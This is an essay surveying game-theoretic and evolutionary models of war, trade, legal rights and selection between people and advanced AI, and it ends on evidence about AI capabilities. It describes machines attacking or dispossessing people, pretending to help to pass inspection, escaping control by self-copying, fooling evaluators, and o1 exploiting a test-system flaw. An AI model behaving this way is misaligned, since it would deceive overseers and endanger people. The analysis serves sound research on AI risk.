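If the machines are peaceful, people get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. If the machines attack, people get 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. Whatever the machines do, people do better by attacking, and the same is true of the machines. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

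Only the order of the payoffs matters, but that order is an assumption. If a surprise attack destroyed so much that it was worth only 2,500 to the attacker, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the real situation might be like this. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to escape.

### Why protection from deletion is not enough

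Threatening machines with punishment would not help, since a machine that already expects deletion has little more to lose. People could instead protect machines from the worst treatment, as animal cruelty laws protect animals. An owner could still make a machine work all day but could not delete it without good reason.

In the model, this means that when people exploit a machine and it obeys, the machine now gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. The machine does better by obeying than by rebelling, which would bring it 1,000, and people do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone.

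This peace is fragile. If a surprise attack is worth 3,999 rather than 5,000, the two sides have only 3,999 to divide. The machine needs more than 1,000 to obey, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, so no division satisfies both. Protection also requires the owner to give up something every day, so machines have reason to doubt that it will last.

### How much trade it takes to keep the peace

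Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. A machine might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. If either side breaks the contract, a court can make it pay damages. Machines would also need property rights, to keep what they earned, and the right to sue over wrongful harm. Otherwise a customer could threaten to destroy a machine unless it worked for nothing.

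Salib and Goldstein rely on a long series of small trades to keep peace between people and machines, since there might be no court left to enforce a contract against destroying each other. Each trade is worth 3 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 but ends trade forever. Over 1,667 trades, each side gains 5,001, so peace is the better choice.

That calculation counts a gain in the distant future as fully as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future gains would generally just mean more trades were needed, but this is true only up to a point. Let d be the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent values a gain next period relative to the same gain now. An endless series of trades is then worth 3 / (1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. If d is lower, no number of trades is enough. If the two sides trade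 every day, they need to value a gain a year away at at least about 80 per cent of the same gain today, which seems reasonable. If they trade once a year, they need to value it at more than 99.94 per cent, which would take extraordinary patience.

Trade also leaves a problem of trust, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Suppose all future trade is worth V to each side. Keeping the peace is then worthwhile only if the chance that the other side will also keep it is at least

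1,000 / (V − 4,000).

Each side must be 99.9 per cent sure that the other will trade if V is 5,001, but only 50 per cent sure if V is 6,000. Salib and Goldstein think changing the law would help, because publicly granting machines rights would show them that people intend to trade.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have had less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. But all of this evidence comes from people, and no person could become a thousand times as capable as their trading partners.

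### Why wasteful wars still happen

Most conflicts end without war, although the payoff table makes war look almost inevitable. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) uses the *bargaining theory of war*, a theory from political science that tries to explain why. According to this theory, fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division would leave both better off. War happens when they cannot agree on a division or cannot trust each other to keep to it.

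Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent of the original resources, from fighting, so any deal that gives both sides more than 40 per cent is better for both. The width of the range of acceptable deals always equals the fraction that war would destroy, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement.

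The two sides may disagree about who would win, however. If p is people's estimate of their own chance of victory and q is the machines' estimate of theirs, a deal is possible only if

(p + q) × (1 − c) ≤ 1.

If each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each demands 56 per cent of the resources, and no deal can satisfy both. Goldstein expects large disagreements of this kind. Tests of AI systems give little evidence of how they would fight, and nobody has fought a war against machines. People might also refuse to believe that a machine they regard as a tool could defeat them. Either side might bluff about its strength, which is easier when the other cannot reliably measure it.

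War can also break out when both sides agree about the odds, if those odds are changing. Suppose there are two rounds, each with resources worth 1 to divide, and the winner of a war in the first round keeps the 80 per cent that survives in both. Machines have a 10 per cent chance of winning now but 90 per cent in the second round. If people attack now, they can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 per round, or 1.44 altogether. If they wait, the machines can expect 0.72 from fighting in the second round, so people can hope for at most 0.28 in that round. Even if the machines gave them everything in the first round, people would get only 1.28 in total, so they would attack.

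The machines could promise to be generous later, but once they were stronger they would have no reason to keep the promise. If their chance of winning rose only to 30 per cent, people could get up to 1.76 by waiting, and a deal would be possible. Sudden jumps in capability are therefore more dangerous than steady growth. Shifts in power also make some compromises difficult. An off-switch, for example, might reassure people, but a machine that accepted one would be weaker in every later negotiation.

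Goldstein thinks a war between people and machines might also be hard to limit. Armies sometimes stop at a coastline or hold back nuclear weapons because each side expects the other to recognise the same limit. The economist Thomas Schelling called such limits *focal points*. Machines may have no cities, civilians or borders that people could offer to spare in return for machines sparing human ones.

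Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities more carefully, capping their growth, giving machines territory and letting them take part in democratic politics. Better measurement would help with disagreements about strength, and a cap would limit changes in power. People would give up more under the other two proposals. They couldn't use the land given to machines, and Moravec considered the vote one of the few advantages people would keep.

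A reader of the online introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that superhuman AI would be less like a rival than a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with. Goldstein largely agrees about extremely powerful machines, and compares a war with them to people stepping on anthills. The paper's theory applies while people can still inflict serious losses on the machines.

### Objections to rights for machines

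Giving machines rights could make it harder to hold people responsible for what the machines do. Suppose a machine running its own delivery business injures a pedestrian. Its developer might tell the victim to sue the machine, which might have no money to pay damages.

Salib and Goldstein compare their proposal to the rights of corporations, which can own property and sign contracts without being conscious. But a corporation, unlike an AI, has human directors whom a court can punish. Salib and Goldstein would welcome laws that hold people accountable for misusing AI, but they think these laws will fail once machines operate without human oversight. A legislature could make both the developer and the machine liable, which would answer much of this objection. The developer would then want a veto over the machine's contracts, which would reduce the independence that was supposed to keep the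 machine peaceful.

Property rights would also create a new competitor, because a machine that kept its profits could bid for land and energy for itself, as Moravec's companies do. The rights that prevent a war could therefore make it easier for machines to price people out of both.

A machine might also use its earnings to buy weapons, political influence or more computing power, until it was strong enough to win a war easily. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights a war is "practically assured", so rights would at worst delay it. They admit that people might have won the earlier war and would have no hope in the later one. Their reply also depends on the payoff table being right. If war without rights is unlikely, granting rights could add more danger than it removes.

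Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. Machines could not buy weapons or influence, or improve themselves without human oversight, and regulators could require them to disclose how they used their computing power. They would have no right to copy themselves freely and no general right to privacy, which might let them hide new abilities. A machine with property would have something to lose, so fines could deter it. Salib and Goldstein also suggest an emergency system that could cripple the production of advanced chips, which would hurt machines much more than people.

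If a machine signs a contract to pay someone and then runs as a million copies, a court has to decide which copies owe the money. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AI systems.

They would rather grant rights too early than too late. They expect that people could still unite to withdraw the rights after a frightening attack. That is plausible, but people might lose influence gradually, without any event frightening enough to unite them.

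### Four games without a friendly judge

These rights and duties all depend on a court that machines cannot ignore. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) starts with a scenario in which a government can punish a machine, then removes people's protections one at a time. The machine gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, and it can either buy the zinc it needs from people or steal it.

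**Credible sanctions.** In the first game, people can punish theft by taking back the zinc and cutting off the machine's electricity or computing power. The machine would rather steal the zinc than buy it, but would rather buy it than steal it and be punished, so it will buy if it expects punishment. It expects punishment only if punishing costs people less than putting up with the theft. If a theft does £10 million of damage and punishing it costs £4 million, the threat is believable. If punishment means shutting down the national grid at a cost of £15 million, the machine can steal safely, because people would lose more by punishing it even though they have the power to do so.

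**Escape to a rival.** In the second game no government can punish the machine, but equally strong machines control neighbouring areas. If the machine takes all of people's zinc, they can move their mines and factories to a rival that takes less. The machine might therefore take only part of the zinc each year so that they stay.

This works only if people can leave and the rivals do not form a cartel. Thompson also assumes that the rival will take less. He suggests it might want less zinc or be more benevolent, but does not model its decision. If every machine wanted the same things, moving might make little difference.

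In the third game, a lone machine taxes people who have nowhere to go. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a warlord who settles in one place may rob people less than a passing bandit does. The settled warlord wants to rob them again next year, so he needs them to plant another crop.

Let S be what the machine gets in the first year if it steals everything. Let s be what it gets in each later year, when people have little reason or ability to produce more. Let T be the yearly tax it could collect without discouraging production. Taxing forever is worth T / (1 − d), and stealing is worth S + d × s / (1 − d). The machine therefore does at least as well by taxing if

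d × (S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is the discounted loss of output if it steals everything. The right side is what it gives up this year by not stealing.

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The condition becomes 90d ≥ 60, so d must be at least 0.67. If the discount factor is 0.9, taxation is worth 400 to the machine and theft is worth 190, so it taxes. If the discount factor is 0.5, taxation is worth 80 and theft 110, so it steals everything.

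The same condition applies when people can flee to a rival. In that game the machine loses future income because people leave, whereas here it loses income because they produce less.

People under such a machine pay tax and get nothing in return. Thompson accepts that the machine might enslave them, but says it would still feed and educate them and give them medical care if that raised their output. The machine would then have no reason to support anyone too old or ill to produce more than they consumed.

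In the last game, the machine has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because it has many rivals and no secure hold over the people it robs. It will steal all of any large surplus, so people produce only enough to live on, which leaves it almost nothing to take. To get more, it has to pay people first and wait for them to mine the zinc.

Thompson took this idea from the economist Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Here the discount factor d measures the machine's patience over the short wait between payment and delivery. The machine pays in advance if d ≥ I / E, where I is what it could earn by ignoring people and E is the value of the zinc it would buy. If I is 15 and E is 30, d must be at least 0.5.

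People do not need to organise a strike for this to work, since anyone who produces a surplus alone will lose it. But Thompson leaves out the possibility that the machine forces people to mine at gunpoint. It might also take back its payment once it has the zinc. Knowledge, such as the formula for a medicine, would be safer payment than gold because people could keep a copy.

Thompson's payoffs don't match his claim that people become worse off with each game. People whom a patient machine pays in advance get the same high payoff as people protected by a government, while taxed people suffer a loss. The fourth game looks bleaker because of its starting point rather than its outcome.

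### The worst case and the patient machine

Thompson concludes that complete predation occurs only if people cannot impose credible sanctions, they have no exit, and the machine is impatient. If each condition had an independent 50 per cent chance, all three would hold 12.5 per cent of the time. But the conditions are unlikely to be independent, because a singleton could rule out both sanctions and escape, leaving people dependent on its patience alone.

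Thompson expects machines to be patient because they can be backed up and need not die. He therefore warns against building machines that care only about the short term, which some safety researchers have proposed to make them easier to shut down. A short-sighted machine might be less likely to plot for years, but if it gained power, it would have little reason to leave people anything for next year.

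However, even a long-lived machine may be impatient if a rival could displace it. Suppose a machine values next year's income at 95 per cent of this year's but sees a 30 per cent chance that a rival will displace it before then. Its effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665, just below the threshold in the example.

Rapid growth has a similar effect, and could make even an immortal machine impatient. If the machine can double its resources every 18 months, as the economy does in Hanson's model, 63 units seized today will grow to about 100 in a year. 100 units of next year's tax are therefore worth only 63 to it now, a discount factor of 0.63. It would steal unless its tax revenue from people also grew quickly.

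### When the land is worth more than the people

Both Thompson's taxes and Salib and Goldstein's trades assume that what people produce remains worth having. Thompson relies on comparative advantage, expecting a superintelligence to leave mining to people so that it can use its computing power for harder problems. But people take up land and energy that the machine could use itself if the people were gone.

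That possibility raises s in Thompson's condition. In his account, s is small because people produce little after the machine has robbed them. If the machine also takes their land and covers it with solar panels, s includes the income from the panels. With S at 100 and T at 40, the discount factor needed to protect people rises quickly as s grows.

| Yearly income after taking everything (s) | Discount factor needed for taxation |
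|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 40 or more | No discount factor is high enough |

Once the machine can earn more from the land each year than it collects in tax, it gains from evicting people both now and later. Patience then strengthens its incentive to evict them, because a patient machine gives more weight to the future years in which it would have their land.

A human body runs on only about 100 watts, but the world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. At the sunlight level that Benson-Tilsen and Soares used, panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity could supply about 46 kilowatts from that area, averaged over day and night. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would be worth about $20,000 a year before the cost of the panels. A machine that needed electricity would keep farmers on the land only if it gained more from them than from the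 panels.

Machines would not necessarily evict farmers soon. They would probably use deserts first, and panels, batteries and cables are expensive. They might also produce people's food on much less land. The danger grows as machines use up the easier sites and learn to build more cheaply.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails if energy limits the machine. It would then want the world's power supply for itself and might let people "starve in the dark". They are more hopeful if the limit is computer chips, because people can live without advanced chips. A machine might then pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its computing power for something else. They add that a very capable machine might solve its energy shortage by inventing fusion power. But a machine that solved its chip shortage would need more energy to run the extra chips, so its limit could also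 shift from chips to energy, the more dangerous case for people.

### Would a superintelligence sell people sunlight?

A machine that has spread through the solar system might not need Earth's fields. In *ASIs Will Not Leave Just a Little Sunlight for Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky considered whether it would at least leave people their sunlight. He compared asking for the sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. Hoping to buy it from the machine, he argued, is like hoping to sell Arnault an Oreo for $77.

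For that sale to work, Arnault must value the biscuit at more than $77 and be unable to get one more cheaply elsewhere. Similarly, people would have to turn Earth's sunlight into something the superintelligence valued more than what it could itself make with that sunlight. Yudkowsky thought this very unlikely.

He did not dispute that trade can benefit a weaker party, but he objected that the textbook argument assumes both parties will continue to exist, and so leaves out the choice between trading with someone and taking what they live on. He mentioned the horses that cars replaced and the European settlers who could have traded peacefully with Native Americans but often gained more by taking their land.

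One reply is that a superintelligence might be content with a few gigawatts and leave the rest of the Sun's energy alone. Yudkowsky answered that if a company's AI wandered into the woods with a solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. Training on hard problems also tends to produce persistence. In one security test, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, started the program itself and obtained the answer. This is good evidence of persistence within a task, but it does not show that a machine would go on to want all the energy it could get.

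Another reader accepted Yudkowsky's conclusion for machines that do not care about people, which leaves open whether machines would care at all. Yudkowsky conceded that a machine that wanted to keep people alive could easily do so. All human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Other readers hoped that a superintelligence would find Earth's living things interesting enough to preserve as a kind of museum. This is possible, but like most museums, it might keep only a few specimens.

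Thompson suggests that people could bribe a self-sufficient machine to stop harming them, and that larger harms would give them more reason to pay. But however great the harm, they could pay only if they owned something that the machine wanted and could not simply take.

The bargaining theory offers a better reply. If a machine would give up less than a billionth of its wealth by sparing Earth, even a small expected loss from a fight would make peace the better choice. People could deter it without a good chance of winning, as long as they could destroy something valuable or briefly delay its expansion. The machine would also need to believe that they would not use the peace to build a rival. But it might be able to block Earth's sunlight without fighting anyone, by building collectors around the Sun. People would then have to threaten something far away that they might not be able to reach.

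## 2026: when selection favours machines that help people

The machines in these bargaining models think ahead when deciding whether to trade or steal. Lo and Zhao ask whether machines could come to help people without thinking about it, because the machines that helped left more copies. Their November 2026 paper opens with Butler's 1863 claim that machines will treat people kindly because they depend on them. They conclude that dependence is not enough. Helpful machines must also leave more copies in the long run than unhelpful ones, which happens only if people can recognise and favour the helpful ones.

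### Copies that fail together

In the model, an *instance* is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard AI model. All the instances in a lineage inherit the same way of behaving. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment. If a cycle lasts three months to a year, 25 to 120 generations of machines pass during one human generation.

In each generation, an instance either spends everything it earns on making more instances or spends a fraction c of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health. Lo and Zhao call the second behaviour "aligned", in a narrower sense than usual, because it concerns only what a machine does, not its goals. Each lineage passes on f, the proportion of its instances that help.

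Instances in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so they can all fail at once. This happens with probability p in each generation, perhaps because of a flaw in the model or a loss of power. A failed instance leaves copies only if it is restored. People can restore it, with capacity hH, and the lineage may have some capacity of its own to do so, hA. Each capacity is the number of copies that a restored instance leaves.

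People try to restore the helpful instances. A helpful instance gets human help with probability s, the *targeting accuracy*, and a self-directed one gets it with probability 1 − s. If s is 1/2, people are choosing at random. A self-directed instance can pay for m copies in a normal generation. The average numbers of copies are then as follows.

| | After a shared failure | In a normal generation |
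|---|---|---|
| **Helpful instance** | s × hH + hA | m × (1 − c) |
| **Self-directed instance** | (1 − s) × hH + hA | m |

### Helping as insurance

Suppose that a shared failure happens once every fifty generations, so p is 0.02, and that helping costs a tenth of an instance's earnings, so c is 0.1. Suppose also that people never make mistakes, that each instance they restore leaves one copy, and that machines cannot restore themselves.

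A lineage that never helps grows fastest for 49 generations, and then the failure wipes it out. A lineage in which every instance helps survives the failure intact, but it gives up a tenth of its growth in each of those 49 generations, so it ends up at 0.6 per cent of the size the unhelpful lineage had reached just before the failure. If a fifth of the instances help, the lineage gives up 2 per cent of its growth in a normal generation and loses four fifths of its instances in the failure, but it still ends up at 7.4 per cent, the best result for any share. With a tenth helping, it would reach 6.1 per cent, and with half, 4 per cent.

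Helping people therefore works like fire insurance, which leaves a household slightly poorer in most years but saves it from ruin. Machines don't have to understand this for selection to work, because lineages that help too little disappear during failures, and those that help too much fall behind between failures.

The advantage of helping people depends on people repairing helpful machines first. If one lineage looks after the power grid and a rival doesn't, and people repair both equally, the helper loses ground. The better grid makes people richer, so they buy more from both lineages, but only the helper uses resources to maintain it. The helper's size relative to its rival halves about every seven generations, even if both are growing. The benefit to machines as a whole could be enormous without affecting which lineage wins. Butler overlooks this because he compares all machines with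 all people and ignores competition among machines.

### How much help selection favours

When people offer repairs but no other rewards, and do better than choosing at random, the share that gives a lineage its fastest long-run growth is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r,

where r = 2s − 1. Any result below 0 counts as 0, and any result above 1 counts as 1.

The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises when failures are common and falls when helping takes more resources. The second is subtracted because people repair some unhelpful machines by mistake, which protects machines that don't help. The third is subtracted because self-repair gives machines another way to survive. The coefficient r is the difference between a helpful machine's chance of repair and an unhelpful one's.

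With p at 0.02 and c at 0.1, the formula gives these shares.

| Targeting accuracy | No self-repair | Self-repair at 5% of human capacity | Self-repair at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.078 | 0.016 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 90 per cent targeting accuracy, helpfulness disappears once machines can do about 6 per cent as much repair as people can. Even with perfect targeting, it disappears at about 20 per cent. Below about 85.5 per cent accuracy, selection favours no help at all, even from machines that depend on people for every repair.

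The outlook improves if people also reward helpful machines in normal times. Let B be the reward as a fraction of a machine's normal earnings. Selection then favours lineages in which every instance helps if

r × B ≥ c.

Lo and Zhao point out the resemblance to Hamilton's rule, which Hendrycks used to argue that kinship gives machines no reason to help people. Here the accuracy of people's rewards takes the place of kinship. At 90 per cent accuracy, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough to offset a 10 per cent loss from helping.

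Paying helpful machines every day therefore works far better than rescuing them after a rare disaster. Customers already do something like this when they pay for a service they like. But customers pay for what helps them, and some of the most valuable services, such as preventing an epidemic, have no single buyer.

### Enough help for people to survive

Selection could favour some helpfulness and still leave people worse off every generation. Lo and Zhao describe the growth of the human population with the equation

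human growth = g + E × (f × b − (1 − f) × d).

Here g is the growth rate without machines, b is the benefit from helpful activity, and d is the damage from self-directed activity. E measures people's exposure to machines, which rises from zero towards a limit, Emax, as machines become more numerous relative to people.

To find the share that people need, set growth to zero with exposure at its limit. This gives g/Emax + f × b − d + f × d = 0, so

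f needed = (d − g/Emax) / (b + d).

Suppose that without machines the human population would grow by 0.2 per generation on the model's logarithmic scale. If Emax is 1, b is 2 and d is 0.5, the share needed is 0.3 / 2.5, or 0.12.

In the table's column for self-repair at 5 per cent of human capacity, selection favours a share of 0.15 when targeting is perfect, and people increase by about 8 per cent a generation. With 95 per cent accuracy the share is 0.09, or about one machine in eleven. Despite this help, once machines are very numerous, people decline by about 7 per cent a generation, which halves the population in a little under ten generations, or roughly 250 years. In this example selection favours some help once accuracy passes 89 per cent, but accuracy must be above 97 per cent for people to avoid decline.

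This outcome also requires machines that can outgrow people without people repairing them. Machines whose numbers multiply by 1.5 in a normal generation easily meet that condition, even if each failure destroys 95 per cent of them.

I chose the values of b and d only to illustrate the equation. Nobody has measured them, and they matter a great deal. If helpful and self-directed activity had equally strong effects and exposure had no limit, half of all machines would have to help. With p at 0.02 and c at 0.1, repairs alone could never reach that share.

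### How machines and people undermine the conditions

A lineage can also insure itself by paying for its own backups. In the model, a unit of earnings spent on helping buys r × hH / c units of repair after a failure. With 90 per cent accuracy, c at 0.1 and hH at 1, that is 8 units. If spare data centres or repair robots provide more than 8 units for the same money, selection favours lineages that stop helping altogether. The change is abrupt because the cheaper insurance completely replaces the other.

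Machines can also become less dependent on people without any new technology. If people can supply only a fixed total amount of repair, doubling the number of machines halves the human help available to each, so a machine's capacity to repair itself doubles relative to that help. If self-repair starts at 1 per cent of human capacity per machine, three doublings take it to 8 per cent, past the 6 per cent at which helpfulness disappears. This dilution applies to engineers' time, electricity and spare chips, but not to a software patch, which can repair a million copies as easily as one. Helpfulness can return if machines cannot keep growing in number without human repairs, because failures then reduce their numbers.

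People may weaken the arrangement themselves, because checking machines costs money. A hospital saves money if it skips auditing its AI suppliers and helps whichever one calls first to ask for help recovering, and it still benefits if another hospital's audits make suppliers behave better. Lo and Zhao model this with careful people, who target their help, and careless people, who choose at random. If both kinds benefit equally from helpful machines, the careful ones gradually disappear.

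Careful people can avoid being outcompeted if they keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but only once there are enough of them. In the example without self-repair, at least 71 per cent of people must be careful, even if they never make a mistake. Below that level, machines have no reason to help, so being careful brings no benefit. Governments could avoid much of this problem by paying for inspections out of taxes. The model leaves this out because people in it inherit whether they are careful, but Lo and Zhao accept that institutions could change the result.

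### Penalties that reward pretence

People might instead punish machines that don't help, by denying them computing power or permission to operate. Lo and Zhao compare four types of machine. One is selfish, one helps, one only pretends to help, and one escapes by copying itself where people have no control. In their example, helping reduces a machine's growth by 10 per cent, pretending by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent. Inspectors misjudge one machine in ten. The table gives each type's growth relative to a selfish machine that nobody punishes.

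| Penalty | Selfish | Helpful | Pretending | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | **0.891** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | **0.819** | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Helpful machines grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Under a milder penalty, selfish machines grow faster. A harsher one harms misjudged helpful machines so much that pretending becomes the safer choice. If inspectors improved and misjudged only one machine in twenty, with other conditions unchanged, no penalty would be harsh enough to make pretending the better choice.

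In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) found a similar danger in a model where machines design their own successors and people decide only how much computing power each design receives. A successor may have little in common with its parent, so success need not increase from one generation to the next. But success approaches the highest level machines can reach if that level is finite and every program has some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, which keeps producing identical copies of itself.

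A program succeeds here by getting computing power from people, by whatever means. If deception adds to a program's score, selection favours deception as well as real ability. A program that earns 80 points through good work and 15 by fooling its evaluators beats an honest one that earns 90. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. That should reduce flattery, though a program might still exploit a flaw in the test. It is also hard to write an objective test of whether a machine is good for people. Even if the programs do well on average, one of them might cause a catastrophe.

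Inspection may also get harder as machines learn more about their inspectors. In *Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution*, Loewith (2025) hypothesizes that how well two parties predict each other helps determine their relationship and who holds power in it. People have generally understood their animals and crops better than the animals and crops understood them. If the hypothesis is right, it would matter directly in the four-type model, because a machine that could predict its inspectors could pretend more easily.

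### After people lose control of copying

Penalties stop working once machines can copy themselves without permission. Any helpfulness that people have established then lasts only if repairs and rewards still favour it. If people repair machines at random and helping reduces reproductive success by 5 per cent, the size of a fully helpful lineage relative to a selfish one falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value over 50 machine generations, or roughly one human generation.

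The decline can be much slower if people still somewhat favour helpful machines. In three simulated cases with 50 machine generations to each human one, the average helpful share during the first human generation was at least 87 per cent. In the long run, selection favoured helpful shares of only 20, 38 and 48 per cent, and machines typically took 12 to 45 human generations to come close to them. The 20 per cent share was below the 33 per cent that people needed in that example. Somebody who watched these machines for thirty years could easily conclude that they would stay helpful.

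Control, like Turing's off-switch, also requires people who can manage without machines. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao apply the insurance argument to people. Keeping up independent skills lowers output in normal times but saves people when the machines fail. The share of people that selection keeps independent equals the chance of a serious failure in a human generation divided by the fraction of output lost to independence. If independence lowers output by 30 per cent, a third of people stay independent when the chance of failure is 10 per cent, but only about 3 per cent do when it is 1 per cent.

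In this model, therefore, when machines are reliable, people keep fewer of the skills they need to control them, and the machines have less need for the insurance that made helping people worthwhile. Few people would want engineers to make AI less reliable for this reason, so people would have to maintain those skills deliberately.

### When one side's decline affects the other

A larger human population can probably repair more machines, so Lo and Zhao let human repair capacity rise and fall with the number of people. More people then make it more worthwhile for machines to help them, and more help allows the population to grow. A shrinking population can likewise lead to less help and further decline.

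Luck can decide the outcome. Two simulations had the same starting numbers and rules, and in both, people needed 32 per cent of machines to help. In the first, machines suffered five shared failures during the first human generation. This kept machines scarce while the human population grew, and by the fourth generation enough machines were helping. Both populations then grew without limit. The second simulation had only one shared failure in the first generation. Machines multiplied quickly, people began to decline, and the share of machines that helped fell to zero. People reached safety within ten generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 runs.

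The outcome is different if machines cannot repair themselves. In another simulation, people's accuracy was only 80 per cent, and 20 per cent of machines helped people, who needed 32 per cent to do so. The human population shrank as machines multiplied. But the smaller population could not repair as many machines, so later failures destroyed most of them, and people recovered. Machines then began to multiply again. Lo and Zhao prove that under these conditions the human population cannot shrink to zero.

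Butler was therefore partly right. Machines' dependence on people can protect people even if the machines don't help enough, because the machines then collapse, but people could suffer badly before that happens. The proof also allows the human population to become so small that, in reality, chance could drive it to extinction.

The protection could also be easy to lose. If machines multiply by 1.5 in a normal generation and a shared failure comes once in twenty generations, the growth equation implies that they can keep growing without people as long as about one instance in 2,200 survives each failure. A few well-protected backups might be enough. If they multiply by only 1.12 and failures come once in ten generations, more than a third of instances have to survive.

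### How far to trust the model

The insurance argument needs some instances of a lineage to help while others don't. Copies with identical weights might all make the same choice, and Lo and Zhao also find that selection then favours either complete helpfulness or none. In the example with p at 0.02 and c at 0.1, complete helpfulness requires an accuracy of at least 99.4 per cent, even if machines cannot repair themselves. This seems a serious weakness in the argument, although copies with different tasks and instructions may not act alike.

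Most of the results also assume that machines reach the favoured share immediately. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines how long such adjustments take. Selection alone can be extremely slow if the best behaviour starts out rare. Machines that pass on what they learn adapt faster, if they learn well enough, and those that also generate and test variants of themselves are faster still. But if they test the variants against the wrong goal, more testing brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their scores keep improving. Faster adaptation would make the assumption of immediate adjustment more realistic without making people safer.

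The human growth equation is the crudest part. It leaves out land, food and energy, and assumes that self-directed machines reduce human growth. Garvey and Fowler (2024), in *The Principle of Competitive Survival*, give a reason to be careful about such terms. They modelled populations competing for resources, tracked what each one consumed, and found that coexistence of all the populations was always stable, unlike in the classical Lotka-Volterra equations. They suggest that the classical equations really describe aggression and warfare.

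Their model is not about AI, but it suggests that extinction in models like Lo and Zhao's may result more from the assumed harm than from competition itself. Population growth is also a poor measure of welfare, since birth rates have fallen in many countries as people became richer.

Lo and Zhao tested how demanding their conditions are by drawing 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative. With repairs as the only incentive and no self-repair, selection favoured some help in 7.9 per cent of the combinations and enough help in 2.4 per cent. A normal-time reward of 20 per cent raised the second figure to 36.4 per cent. Combining more favourable ranges for failures, accuracy, costs and the share people need raised it to 99.7 per cent. These figures support the case for rewarding helpful machines before anything goes wrong, but they are not forecasts, because nobody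 knows which values are realistic.

### Too little governance and too much

Chakraborty models people and machines that already benefit each other to find out whether their relationship will be stable. The equations track physical security, trust and social acceptance on both sides, and how far machines have developed. The relationship is guaranteed to be stable if the forces restraining the system, including governance, outweigh the strongest reinforcement between the two sides. Otherwise, each side's gains can keep increasing the other's, as happens in the Lotka-Volterra equations when both sides help each other strongly.

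Chakraborty proves that if the restraining forces are strong enough, the system ends up in the same state wherever it starts, but not that people are well off in that state. The proof cannot apply to the main set of simulations, because different starting points led to different outcomes there. Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5 per cent led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to domination by AI, and 7 per cent to a lasting relationship with little benefit. The outcome depended mainly on how developed the machines were at the start.

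An index of coexistence, which is close to 1 when both sides do well with little conflict, was 0.99 with moderate governance. It fell to 0.32 without governance and to 0.35 with heavy governance, which prevented domination but held back the development that made machines useful. Heavy governance also made the system fragile. After a shock to governance, recovery took 85 units of time, compared with no more than 7.4 under moderate governance. Chakraborty describes the simulations as tests of the model's consistency rather than measurements of any society, so the figures are weak evidence of how likely each outcome is.

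Both models suggest that it matters how far machines have developed or multiplied before people can restrain them effectively. In both, restraint can also be too strong, though in Lo and Zhao's model this is because harsh penalties favour machines that pretend to help. Chakraborty does not consider who would pay for governance or whether they would keep paying. Lo and Zhao expect governance to fail on this point if everyone benefits from it but only some people pay.

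## 2025 and 2026: what can be measured so far

Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these models, such as how accurately people reward helpful machines. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the data needed to track AI's effects are hard to keep current as the technology advances. Even so, by December 2026 there is useful evidence about what machines can do, which workers they may be displacing, and what their owners are outbidding other people for.

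### What machines can do

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below any point can stray from a known estimate. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. The proof is 17 million lines long (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

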